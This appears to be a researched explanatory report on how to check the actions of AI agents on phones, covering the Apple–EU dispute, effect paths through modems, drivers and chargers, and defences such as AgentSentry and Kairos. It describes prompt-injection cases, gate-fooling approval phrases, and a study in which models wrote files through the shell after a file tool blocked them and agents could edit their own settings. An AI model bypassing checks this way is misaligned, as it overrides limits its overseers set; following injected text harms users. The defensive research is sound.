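# AI agents on phones: when software checks are enough and when every path to an effect must be controlled

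## What does it mean to control an agent's actions, and what is in dispute?

An AI agent on a phone is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating the phone for its user. It can send messages, open files, pay for things, change settings or switch on the microphone. Controlling such an agent means checking the actions it proposes before they take effect, and blocking some of them. Operating systems have long done this for ordinary apps. Agents are harder to control because they take instructions from the text they process, which anyone could have written. In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent acts on them as if the user had typed them.

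How deep in the phone the checks have to go is an open question. A phone contains several small computers besides the one that runs the apps, including the modem, and a check on one does not automatically cover the others. This matters in practice because a manufacturer can add software checks to existing phones with an update, but checks that need new chips require new phones.

### Request, permission and effect

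*Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) analyzes a simple case in which a user tells an assistant to attach the file Tax Return.pdf to a message and send it to Alice.

The *request* is the action, file and recipient that the assistant passes to the phone's software. The *permission* is the phone's record that this assistant may take this kind of action. The *effect* is the file leaving the phone, which nobody can undo. More generally, an effect is any change or disclosure that matters outside the agent, such as a payment, a deleted photo or a recording.

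A request can be wrong even when the permission is fine. Suppose injected text leads the assistant to ask that the tax file go to a stranger. The assistant's permission to send messages covers this request. Das complains that permissions of this kind treat the hundredth message exactly like the first. The effect can also be wrong when both the request and the permission are fine. In another of Das's cases, a protected processor correctly approves a message to Alice's address, but compromised operating-system code swaps in an attacker's address before the message goes out, so the attacker receives the tax return.

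Much depends on where the check runs. A check inside the assistant comes earliest and is probably the weakest, since whatever misled the assistant may also mislead the check. The operating system can check when the assistant calls the messaging function. The assistant cannot alter that check, but to catch the stranger's address, the check needs a record of what the user asked for as well as a list of what the app may do. If a protected processor issues the approval, the operating system cannot forge one, but it can still alter what happens afterwards. The last place to check is the component that transmits the message. A *final check* there examines the file and address about to go out, and Das's scheme relies on it to compare them with the exact act the user approved.

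Any check that an action must pass before it takes effect counts as *mediation*. Even a detailed log does not count, because people read it only after the action has taken effect, for example after an agent has sent a tax return to someone else's server.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The usual standard for such a check is more than fifty years old. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, dealt with shared computers whose users held different security clearances. Anderson described a *reference monitor*, which validates every reference that a running program makes to data, to other programs or to peripherals against what the program's user may do. He set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it:

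- it must be tamper-proof;
- the system must invoke it every time;
- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A mechanism can meet some of these requirements and miss others. A check in the messaging app may be compact and well protected, but if the assistant can send the tax file by email instead, the check fails the second requirement, and its other strengths matter little. A check spread throughout a modern operating system may catch nearly every outgoing file, but nobody can test it completely.

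In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned the second requirement into a principle for whole systems, which they called *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. A phone permission that a user grants once and an app relies on for months is one such remembered result.

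Both texts concern access to objects inside a computer. With an agent, what needs protection is more often an effect, and a phone may be able to produce the same effect in several ways. An *effect path* is any chain of software, firmware and hardware that can produce a given effect. Complete mediation of an effect means that every one of its effect paths passes through a check. This property is specific to each effect, so a phone might have it for payments from one wallet but not for files.

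### The parts of the phone that matter here

Every security claim depends on certain hardware and software components working correctly. Together, these components are called the *trusted computing base*. "Trusted" here means only that if a component fails or an attacker takes it over, the claim fails too. When a check runs in the core of the operating system, the base includes that core and any hardware that can overwrite its memory.

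*Firmware* is the software built into a chip or peripheral. The modem runs its own firmware, and the Wi-Fi chip and an attached accessory may too, usually outside the operating system's control. Manufacturers can often update firmware, so changing it does not count as a *hardware redesign*, which means new chips or wiring.

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of the main processor that hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system. Small programs can run there even when an attacker controls the operating system. Apple's Secure Enclave does a similar job with a separate processor on the same chip. A *secure element* is a separate tamper-resistant chip that holds keys and performs a few security functions, such as card payments. These components are good at guarding keys and signing approvals, but having them in a phone does not by itself mean that outgoing messages must pass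 through them.

*Attestation* is signed evidence, traceable to a manufacturer, about a device's software or keys. A bank's server might use it to confirm that a phone started with a genuine operating system. Attestation does not show that a check cannot be bypassed, because a phone can provide accurate evidence about its software and still contain a second route around the check.

*Assurance* is the degree of justified confidence in a security claim. Certification schemes define *assurance levels*, which are grades of assurance that each require specified evidence. Two phones with identical checks can merit different assurance if one maker has let an outside laboratory examine its design and the other offers only its own claims.

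### Apple, the Commission and the iPhone

The current dispute grew out of competition law. Under Article 6(7) of the European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), "gatekeepers", the companies that run the largest digital platforms, must give third parties the same hardware and software features of the operating system that their own services use, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. On 8 June 2026 Apple unveiled Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, and said it would not ship on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says regulators read the law as requiring the company to let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, access files and act in any app, without the user's continuing visibility and control. Apple had offered an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants would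 reach the same features. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

The Commission gives a different account of what seem to be the same 18 months. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple's Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, called Apple's request an exemption from its obligations and "not an option". In Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026), he says rival assistants would not have "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users". He also addressed security, accusing Apple of failing to build an interoperability solution that met EU privacy and security standards. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out a weakness in Apple's position, which is that the company is launching Siri AI on the Mac, a relatively unrestricted system where third-party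 assistants also carry risks.

*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June. The call did not settle the matter. In November Apple opened Siri AI to all app developers, which lets apps connect to Apple's assistant but does not give rival assistants the access to the iPhone that they want. The German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* said that talks with Brussels were continuing and that there was no agreement or launch date. Around the start of December, Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses* still listed the assistant as unavailable on iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches in the EU.

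Android has moved faster. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) reports that on 16 July the Commission ordered Google to open 11 Android features to rival AI services. Six, including ambient microphone, camera and screen data, must be open to any third-party app. Google may require certification for the other five, which include operating apps through simulated taps and typing, but users can opt out of it for a particular service. Google has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision and grant interim relief, according to *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (Macfarlanes, 2026). Draft terms are still due on 1 February 2027, which leaves time for software changes but hardly any for new chips.

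### The disputed claim

In August 2026, Sangam Das, an independent inventor in Balasore, India, proposed a way to resolve the Apple dispute. Under the arrangement, which Das calls "execution finality," an assistant may request anything, but no request takes effect until a final check has matched the actual operation to a specific approval. Das writes that hardware redesign "is not a prerequisite for obtaining meaningful execution-finality protection" and that phone makers could add the protection to existing platforms in steps. New hardware may be necessary only where the desired level of assurance requires showing that every relevant hardware and firmware path is controlled.

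The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not endorsed it. The listing for a September version, *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (Das, 2026), marks it as an individual draft outside the streams that lead to publication. In that version, Das says that the performance figures are illustrative estimates and that the published reference code runs in a virtual test environment. The proposal is therefore an argument about how phones could work, and nobody has shown it working on one.

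Two of the draft's requirements are in tension with its main claim. First, the component that validates requests must be rooted in hardware, because "software-only enforcement is insufficient". Second, the final check must be on every real path to the effect. If there is another way to send the message, export the data, release the sensor reading or make the payment, "the architecture fails".

The hardware requirement is the easier one to reconcile, because it doesn't require new hardware. Das means the Secure Enclave and its equivalents, and recommends starting with Apple devices and high-end Qualcomm and MediaTek chips, which already contain a protected processor. That processor can protect the approval, but not the step where the message is sent. Das refuses to trust the operating system with final authority, yet on a phone where the sending component is ordinary operating-system code,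 an attacker who controls the operating system also controls the final check. Das partly concedes this in the draft, which expressly does not claim that every operating system already exposes the boundaries where such checks would have to sit.

The requirement about paths is harder to reconcile with "meaningful" protection. If a single open path means failure, a phone with unexamined firmware paths seems unable to offer such protection unless something limits who can use those paths. On the most charitable reading, both of Das's statements are true because they apply to different attackers. A malicious web page can make an assistant ask for the wrong thing, but it can't ordinarily reprogram the modem, so closing every path within the assistant's reach is enough to stop it. The same phone may give some effects no protection from an attacker who already runs code in the modem.

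The draft's requirement, though, covers every real path and specifies no attacker, and its list of possible bypasses ranges from accessibility services to drivers. Das is also inconsistent about how serious a gap would be. He ends the list of requirements by saying that the architecture would "weaken significantly" if any one of them failed, which is milder than saying it would fail. Step-by-step deployment depends on that milder claim.

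The meaning of "demonstrable" also matters. A phone might have a check on every path while its maker cannot prove it, because the firmware of some component is closed to inspection or too large to analyse. Anderson's third requirement addresses this problem. If Das's exception covers such cases, new hardware at the highest assurance level might add little protection to a phone that was already sound, but it would give an assessor a design simple enough to check.

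## By which paths can an action on a phone take effect?

Das's demand for a check on every real path can be met only after someone has listed the paths. They run through the phone's smaller computers as well as the apps on the screen.

### The computers inside a phone

The main processor runs Android or iOS and the apps. An Android phone also has a graphics processor, processors for the cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth connections, and other specialised chips (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024, *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?*). Each runs its own firmware independently of Android. Android reaches a chip through a *driver*, operating-system software that passes work to that chip. Some of the chips also exchange data directly with each other, for example to coordinate their use of radio frequencies. Klischies and colleagues note that an attacker can exploit a flaw in a Bluetooth component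 to eavesdrop on Wi-Fi traffic.

| Component | What it runs | Direct access to main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Operating system, apps and the trusted execution environment | Yes |
| Graphics and signal processors | Own firmware | Yes, for the data they work on |
| Modem | Own firmware, on several processors | Usually, to areas it shares with the main processor |
| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth chips | Own firmware | Wi-Fi often, Bluetooth less often |
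| SIM and secure element | Own firmware and small applications | No |
| Accessory attached by USB or Bluetooth | Own firmware | Normally no, since it exchanges messages with a controller in the phone |

Direct access matters because main memory holds the operating system, its checks and the user's open files. How much of that memory a chip can reach depends on the wiring and on whether the phone has an IOMMU that restricts the chip.

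The modem is probably the most complicated of these components. *Operator, can you hear me?* (Vlad, Mao and colleagues, 2026) examines a 5G modem from the chip maker UNISOC. Its processor for network protocols depends on a signal processor, another co-processor for the radio link, an encryption engine, the SIM and an audio component for voice calls. The main processor controls when the modem connects, but the modem's firmware handles the exchange with the network. The modem studied was in a module sold for routers and industrial equipment, so the layout in a given phone may differ.

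A chip with its own firmware can still depend on the operating system. On that module, a Linux system loads the modem's firmware and checks its signature purely in software. Once the researchers had full control of Linux, they could run modified firmware on the modem. *FAARM* (2025) describes a similar gap in Mali graphics processors, where the ordinary operating system loads the firmware and nothing validates it cryptographically. On hardware like this, an attacker who takes over the operating system may be able to take over the chips below it too, so moving a check into such a chip would gain little.

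The SIM is also a computer, and the mobile operator controls it. Gunn, Asokan and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices*, explain that a modern SIM can hold several small applications, each of which the operator must authorise. These applications can prompt the user or start actions through a toolkit in the phone's operating system, and operators have used them for mobile banking and money transfer. SIM overlays, thin chips that sit on top of the SIM card, can also start, intercept or block communications. The phone maker therefore does not control every component that can start a message or a payment.

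### The paths, from apps to cloud accounts

An agent's everyday paths lie above the operating system. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of Android built for agents and sorts the ways an agent can act into four: an app's programming interface, a command line, a structured description of the screen, and the screen itself, which the agent reads and taps as a person would. On an ordinary Android phone, simulated taps often go through *accessibility services*, which let one program press another's buttons so that people with disabilities can operate apps by other means. Android's developer command line, or *shell*, can also simulate taps, as well as copy files. An agent might also use a browser in which the user is already signed in to email, or hand a file to another app through the share menu.

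These paths would be easier to guard if they all went through one interface. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares today's agents to software from before operating systems, because each tool reaches files and the network in its own way. An add-on can also replace a trusted tool with an altered version. The agent's usual call then runs different code, so a list of paths that was once correct may become wrong.

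*ZeroGate* (2026), a proposal for a checkpoint that agent actions must pass, adds routes that are easy to forget: retries after a failure, spare credentials, direct calls to a service's software library, and background processes. Retries are especially risky. If the retry code goes ahead whenever the checkpoint fails to respond, an attacker can get an action through by making the checkpoint fail.

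Drivers and system services inside the operating system act on behalf of every app, and a check at the boundary between apps and the system does not cover what they do on their own. On the iPhone, according to *ARIstoteles* (2026), information from the modem passes through the core of the operating system to a service called CommCenter. CommCenter is therefore an obvious place to check calls and texts, but it is also an attractive target, because an attacker may be able to reach it over the network without the user doing anything. *ARIstoteles* found almost no public security research on CommCenter beyond its handling of text messages.

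A phone maker generally needs the chip maker's help to repair a driver or add a check to one. Klischies and colleagues point out that chip makers write the drivers as well as the firmware, and that four companies (Qualcomm, MediaTek, Samsung and Unisoc) supply 99% of the chipsets in Android phones.

Firmware and peripherals lie below the operating system, and the user's cloud accounts are outside the phone. If Tax Return.pdf is also in the user's online storage, an agent with the login can share it with a stranger from the storage company's server, without the file passing through the phone. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), which proposes rules for approving high-risk AI actions, warns that even if one component acts only on a valid approval, an agent can still use an unguarded administrative interface, an alternative tool or a login of its own. A new chip in the phone would not block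 the cloud path, so either the storage company must check the action or the agent must not have the login.

For each path the tax file can take, the table below gives the last component that can read both the file and the recipient, since a final check must read both. Files that leave a phone wirelessly pass through a radio chip last, but a check there would usually be useless because mail and messaging apps encrypt the file before the chip receives it.

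| Where | Path | Last component before the effect that can read file and recipient | Who controls that component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above | Interface that a messaging app offers to assistants | Messaging app | The app's developer |
| Above | Simulated taps in the same app | Messaging app | The app's developer |
| Above | Shell command that uploads the file | Program that the command starts | Whoever wrote the program, possibly the agent |
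| Above | Webmail in a signed-in browser | Browser | The browser's developer, though the mail provider writes the page |
| Above | Share menu, to an app that copies its files online | The receiving app | That app's developer |
| Inside | System service that sends picture messages | The service | Operating-system or phone maker |
| Inside | Compromised driver that copies the file from memory | The driver | Normally the chip maker, now the attacker |
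| Below | Compromised modem that has obtained a readable copy | Modem firmware | Normally the chip maker, now the attacker |
| Beside | USB device with access to files | The phone's file-transfer service | Operating-system or phone maker |
| Beside | Sharing a copy from the user's cloud account | The storage company's server | The storage company |

There are fewer places to check than paths. The assistant interface and the simulated taps both end in the messaging app, so one check in that app covers both. But a phone maker can't build all the necessary checks alone, because app developers and the storage company control several of the components. If an attacker already controls the last component, as with the compromised driver or modem, the only defence left is to prevent it from getting a readable copy of the file.

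### Two kinds of threat from a peripheral

A hostile modem, camera or accessory can attack the main processor's memory. If it succeeds, it can read the tax file before any app encrypts it, or alter the code that performs the check. An IOMMU is meant to prevent this by limiting which memory a peripheral can access.

A peripheral can also produce an effect by itself. A modem has a radio, access to the SIM and a working subscription, so it can place a call or text a premium-rate number without touching the main processor's memory. Limiting its access to that memory would not prevent this. However, the modem can disclose only data it has, so hostile firmware would have to break into main memory or intercept the tax file on an unencrypted connection before it could leak the file.

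Four documented cases, none involving an AI agent, show that actions can take effect through the lower paths. Attackers used the iPhone flaw against victims, while in the other three cases researchers demonstrated what an attacker could do.

#### Samsung modems

Willis (2023), of Google's security research team Project Zero, announced that the team had found eighteen flaws in Samsung's Exynos modems. Project Zero's tests confirmed that four let an attacker who knew only the victim's phone number take control of the modem over the internet, without the victim doing anything. The other fourteen were less severe because they required a malicious network operator or local access to the device. Affected products probably included Samsung's Galaxy S22 series, Google's Pixel 6 and 7, and several Vivo phones.

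Google fixed the four worst flaws on its Pixels in the March 2023 update. Owners of other phones had to wait for their manufacturer to release a fix. In the meantime, they could protect themselves by switching off Wi-Fi calling and calls over 4G, unless their carrier controlled those settings.

Willis describes control of the modem and does not claim that it extended to Android or the user's files. Control of the modem is enough to bypass a check in Android on calls and texts, because a message that the modem composes and sends itself never reaches that check.

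Such flaws can also last a long time. Klischies and colleagues collected 3,676 chipset vulnerabilities and found that they often recur in several generations of chips. Manufacturers seldom met the customary 90-day deadline for dealing with them, and it was often unclear whether or when a particular phone would get the update.

#### Undocumented iPhone registers

The attackers targeted main memory in Operation Triangulation, a spyware campaign that hit the iPhones of researchers at the security company Kaspersky. Kaspersky's Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) traced one step of the attack to hardware registers, control points built into a chip, in the graphics coprocessor. They found no mention of these registers in Apple's firmware or published code. The attackers had already used other flaws to read and write the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. They then used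 the registers to bypass a hardware protection that guards the most sensitive parts of that memory even after such a break-in, and gained full control of the phone.

Apple blocked this path in iOS 16.6 by adding the registers' addresses to a list that the kernel uses to restrict access, so the fix did not require a new chip. In January 2024, Larin and colleagues added that the feature apparently gave direct access to the chip's cache, a small, fast store for data in use. They still did not know how the attackers had learned of the feature.

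They concluded that advanced hardware protections are useless against a sophisticated attacker if another hardware feature can bypass them. Someone trying to list every path would have missed this one, even after reading the available code carefully. A hardware redesign might not solve the problem either, since new chips can have undocumented features of their own. Still, the attackers could use the registers only after breaking into the kernel, which takes far more than a prompt injection.

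#### A laptop camera's warning light

In *iSeeYou*, Brocker and Checkoway (2014) switched off the warning light on a MacBook's built-in camera while the camera was recording, even though Apple had wired the light to come on whenever the camera's sensor was sending images. They did it by changing the camera's firmware, which an ordinary program could do without administrator rights. With other firmware, the same camera acted as a keyboard and typed commands into the computer. They disabled the light only on Apple's first generation of built-in cameras, used until roughly 2008, and made no claim about later models.

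Their comparison of remedies is directly relevant to the phone dispute. New hardware would have stopped every program from reprogramming the camera, even one with administrator rights, but nobody could add it to laptops already sold. New firmware would not have helped, because a program could replace whatever firmware the camera's chip was running. An extension to the operating system, which they wrote and released, protected existing laptops from ordinary programs. It could not reliably stop a program with administrator rights, because such a program could alter the operating system itself.

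The older camera connected by USB, but in the 2013 MacBook Air Apple used PCIe, an internal connection through which a compromised camera might reach main memory directly. Brocker and Checkoway considered this a significantly stronger capability than USB access.

#### Malicious chargers

For about a decade, phones have required the user's approval before a USB device can read their files. *ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap malicious charger that approves its own access by imitating the user's input. It gained access to pictures, documents and app data on every phone tested, from eight manufacturers including the six largest. On phones from two manufacturers, the attacks could extract files even while the phone was locked.

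The charger does not fit neatly into either kind of peripheral threat. It did not need to attack the phone's memory, but it could not have obtained the files without the phone's software. That software ran its check as designed and released the files, but the approval came from the charger, not the user. A path can therefore remain open despite a check if the component requesting access can also approve the request.

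All but one of the manufacturers acknowledged the attacks and began working on fixes. NVD's *CVE-2025-24193 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that Apple fixed its flaw in iOS 18.4 with improved authentication. Android was further behind. Draschbacher and Maar's slides for the 2025 Black Hat Asia conference, *Watch Your Phone*, list one Android fix as partial and another as pending. The two also complained that manufacturers were slow to require authentication before file access.

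iOS 26 has since added a permission request for USB devices. Previously, unlocking the phone was enough to give a connected device access, as heise's *USB devices on the iPhone* reports. The extra request helps against a charger that relies on people unlocking their phones. Against a charger that can imitate a tap it may help less, unless the phone also asks for a fingerprint, a face or a passcode, which the charger cannot supply.

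## When are checks in software enough?

Against an attacker who can only plant text for the agent to read, a software check can be enough if three conditions hold:

- the agent cannot break out of the place where it runs, or change the check;
- no attacker controls the operating system that enforces the check;
- every path from the agent to the protected effect passes through the check.

The condition about paths is complete mediation, limited to the paths the agent can reach. A modem that can send a text by itself does not violate this condition, as long as nothing the agent does can make it send one.

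If these conditions are met, the check receives every action, but it may still judge some of them wrongly. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls the guarantee that no effect gets past the check *confinement*, and the decision about which effects to release *authorization*. A design can guarantee confinement if its assumptions are true, but researchers can only measure how good its authorization is.

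### Five places for a check

| Position | What the check can see | What has to be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model reads | The model's obedience |
| Agent program | That program's tool calls and their details | The program's code and settings |
| Tool gateway, a separate program that passes on approved calls | Calls to every tool connected to it | The gateway, and the absence of any other way to act |
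| Operating system | Which app wants which file or service | The kernel and the system services |
| Input and output boundary | Every file operation and network request that leaves the agent's enclosure | The enclosure, the monitor at its edge and the system that hosts them |

Checks further down the table generally cover more paths but have less information about what an action means. A tool gateway might receive a call that names the file to send, Tax Return.pdf, and the recipient, Alice. If the agent instead writes a short script that uploads the file, the gateway may detect only that a script ran. A monitor at the boundary catches the upload either way, but it receives a network request to some server, which it has to decrypt before working out whether the user wanted it.

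### Why a rule in the prompt is not a reference monitor

The easiest check to add is a sentence in the agent's standing instructions, such as a ban on sending files to anyone the user has not named. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited defences of this kind against Anderson's three requirements in *Ring-0 by Default*, and rules in the prompt failed all three. The system does not enforce the rule every time, because the model may not follow it. The rule is not tamper-proof, because it reaches the model in the same input as any email the agent reads, and text in the email can override it. Nobody can verify the rule either, because its effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can fully inspect. Marking untrusted text with special delimiters failed in the same way. Training a model to rank instructions by their source partly met one requirement and failed the other two.

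System prompts alone cannot solve prompt injection, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. They may still make attacks rarer, but a phone maker can't base a guarantee on them.

The audit is part of a larger comparison between agents and operating systems. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks, such as access checks and memory limits, and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. Only 11 had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, and 65 had none. In another 26 cases the function existed, but its protection depended on the model following instructions or on a check that another path bypassed. Most of these verdicts rest on the researchers' reading of documentation and designs. They tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on three command-line coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI).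 In some runs a script issued the tool calls instead of a model, which showed what the agent program would block regardless of the model's behavior. In other runs a real model chose the actions. The experiments confirmed 16 verdicts, refined seven and changed two.

The clearest result is that these agents put checks in individual tools. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the permitted folder even in the most permissive mode, but a shell command could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the model wrote the file through the shell, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. In the same mode, all three agents could edit their own settings files. Two of the agents can use a second model to approve actions. When that model failed to answer properly, they blocked the action, which is the safe response. However, the approving model reads text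 that the agent controls, so the agent may be able to influence it.

According to Li and colleagues, several kinds of check outside the model cannot be tampered with or bypassed, but only on the paths those checks cover. They did not test phones. A phone assistant usually has no shell, but it may have an equivalent way around a check. For example, an assistant that cannot send a file through the messaging app's programming interface may be able to open the app and tap the send button.

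### Permissions that last for one task

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSentry, a check designed for an unmodified mobile operating system. AgentSentry ties permissions to the task instead of the agent. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to register an account with an app and fetch the verification code from an email.

1. AgentSentry turns the request into a structured description of the task.
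2. It uses prepared templates to build a short list of rules. Each rule names an agent, a resource, an operation and the task for which it applies. In this case the rules allow the agent to read emails from the app's domain, but not to send any.
3. It intercepts each action the agent attempts and blocks it unless a rule explicitly allows it.
4. When the task ends, it revokes the permissions.

Cai and colleagues tested AgentSentry on an Android emulator, using a verification email that also told the agent to send the user's emails to an attacker. The agent obeyed when it ran without AgentSentry. With AgentSentry, it read the verification code and finished the registration but could not send the emails.

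This demonstration is the only evidence. The three-page paper reports no attack rate, task success rate or overhead, so it is hard to say how often the generated rules would be too loose or too strict. The example is also easy because registering an account does not require sending email. Emailing the tax return to Alice does, so the rule would also have to limit the recipient to Alice. AgentSentry's rules can restrict an email by its sender, so they could presumably restrict it by recipient too. A stricter design would bind the approval to the exact message. The paper doesn't explain how AgentSentry recognises that a simulated tap at a given point on the screen means "send".

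Cai and colleagues' threat model matches the three conditions fairly closely. They assume that the operating system is uncompromised, the agent program is trustworthy and the attacker can only plant text for the agent to read.

### Holding effects at the boundary

Kairos, the system that Hempel and colleagues built, makes weaker assumptions about the agent. It treats the agent as possibly hostile and never looks inside it. The agent is kept with its tools, memory and scripts in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Only three channels lead out: for files, for the network and for talking to the user. A tool call and a script that do the same thing therefore reach the monitor as the same kind of event.

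Some actions look harmless until later. In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a small program that runs automatically whenever the agent saves a version of its code. Such programs are common, so a strict monitor that refused them all would block a lot of legitimate work. But this one steals the user's private key. Kairos can postpone the decision, as follows:

1. The agent tries to write a file or send a request. If one of the operator's rules forbids this, Kairos refuses.
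2. Otherwise Kairos checks where the values that steer the action came from. A recipient named in the user's task counts as trusted if the operator's policy says so, but a recipient that appears only in an email does not. Kairos also checks whether the data may go to that destination.
3. If both checks succeed, Kairos releases the effect. If either fails, it defers the effect.
4. The agent carries on while Kairos holds the effect. File changes go into a temporary copy, and the agent gets a stand-in reply to a held request. If the agent needs the real reply, Kairos has to decide before sending the request.
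5. A language model or a person reviews the deferred effects, together with the user's task and what the agent did next. The reviewer releases or refuses each one, but cannot override a rule that forbids an effect.

In the example, Kairos defers the installation. The program then runs and tries to send the key, which the rules forbid. The reviewer discards the program because of this attempt, before it reaches the user's real files.

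Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three collections of simulated tasks. The main one, AgentDojo, has 97 user tasks and 629 cases in which an attacker has planted instructions. The figures below compare an undefended agent with the same agent under Kairos.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
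| AgentDyn, with open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, with an attacker that rewrites its instructions | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | Not reported |

On AgentDojo, a version of Kairos that refused every doubtful effect stopped attacks about equally well but completed only 42.7% of tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL, an earlier defence that generates a program from the user's task and lets the agent run only that program, cut successful attacks to 0.2% but completed only 38.0%. Deferral seems to recover most of the usefulness that stricter designs lose. Deferral worked less well on open-ended tasks under attack, where later steps often depend on an effect that Kairos is still holding.

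The delay was small, at about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. The reviewing model increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 17.7%, and by 33.6% during attacks.

These results mostly measure authorization. Because the test collections simulate their tools, Hempel and colleagues fed the tool calls to Kairos through an adapter, without the virtual machine. They ran each configuration only once. The adaptive attacker could see only whether an attack had worked, so an attacker that knew the design might do better. The attacks that still succeeded targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's.

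Confinement works only if the three channels are the only way out and the host and monitor work correctly. Kairos does not defend against an agent that escapes from the virtual machine. A phone version would also need a channel for every app the agent operates. If the agent acts by tapping on screens, the monitor will receive taps and have to infer which messages and payments they cause.

### Policies that no gate can enforce

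Even a check that covers every path cannot enforce every policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out which policies can be enforced. In this theory, a *gate* uses the proposed action and the actions already carried out to decide whether to allow, block or replace the proposed action before it takes effect.

A gate is *sound* if the actions that go through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never blocks or alters anything when the agent's whole sequence of proposals complies with the policy. A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless, and one that allows everything is transparent but offers no protection.

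Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent only for *safety* policies. Every breach of such a policy happens at a definite point, and nothing the agent does afterwards can repair it. The gate must also be able to recognise, from the information it has, when the next action would breach the policy. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access both meet these requirements.

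A gate that can only allow or block each action cannot enforce the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must decide on the payment before the confirmation arrives. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the agent has broken the policy and the money is gone. If it blocks the payment, it may be stopping an agent that was about to confirm. The gate can enforce the reverse order, "no payment without an earlier confirmation". The ability to defer actions lets a monitor enforce more policies, including the original one, since it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives.

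This limit applies wherever the gate runs. Moving it from the operating system into a new chip would not make the payment policy enforceable.

For many policies, the harder problem is recognizing a violation. To enforce a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, someone or something must decide what counts as personal data. Ray's proof assumes such decisions are correct, but a real gate often has to rely on a language model, which will miss some violations and block some legitimate actions. In one experiment, Ray ran an agent 949 times with each of two models as the gate, and 949 times without a gate. The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls and lowered task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. The more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, a reduction small enough that it could be due to chance.

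Ray also tested 11 models by inserting a short phrase into the text they had to judge, which claimed that an administrator had already given approval. Eight of them missed more violations, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. In a further experiment, some attacks succeeded only when a gate was present, because blocking one action can change what the agent tries next. If a fixed rule can express the policy, as with a spending limit, using one avoids relying on a judge that attackers can persuade.

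### What Google and Apple have built

According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini starts operating apps only when the user tells it to, and can reach only the apps the user has allowed. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. The user can watch what it does, and a notification that the user can't dismiss stays on the screen while it works. Google has also announced a history of which assistants were active and which apps they used in the past 24 hours, but this only logs their activity and doesn't mediate it. Google says it is still building Android's protections against prompt injection.

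Google's own expectations appear to have been modest in February. That month, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* reported that a test version of the Google app contained warnings for users to supervise the agent closely and not to use screen automation for tasks involving sensitive information.

Google's *The Intelligent OS* introduces AppFunctions, which let an app offer its data and functions directly to agents. This should make checking easier, because a function call can specify the file and recipient, which a tap cannot.

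For tasks that Gemini carries out in the cloud, Google uses a design closer to Kairos. The agent browses and runs code in isolated virtual machines, and fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses the agent can open or send data to. These protections do not cover Gemini's taps in apps on the phone.

Apple puts its main checks in the operating system, between Siri's model and the apps. *Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's 2026 developer conference, explains that an app offers an action to Siri by adopting a standard template, such as the one for deleting photos. Apple assigns each template a risk based on its side effects. When the model chooses an action, the system combines that risk with the current situation to decide whether to ask the user. If the user declines, the action does not run.

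Whether an action is safe depends on the current situation, and even setting a timer can be risky. An attacker's hidden text could make the model write new instructions into the timer's label, and Siri would read them the next time the user asked for a list of timers. A check that looked at each action on its own would probably allow both steps.

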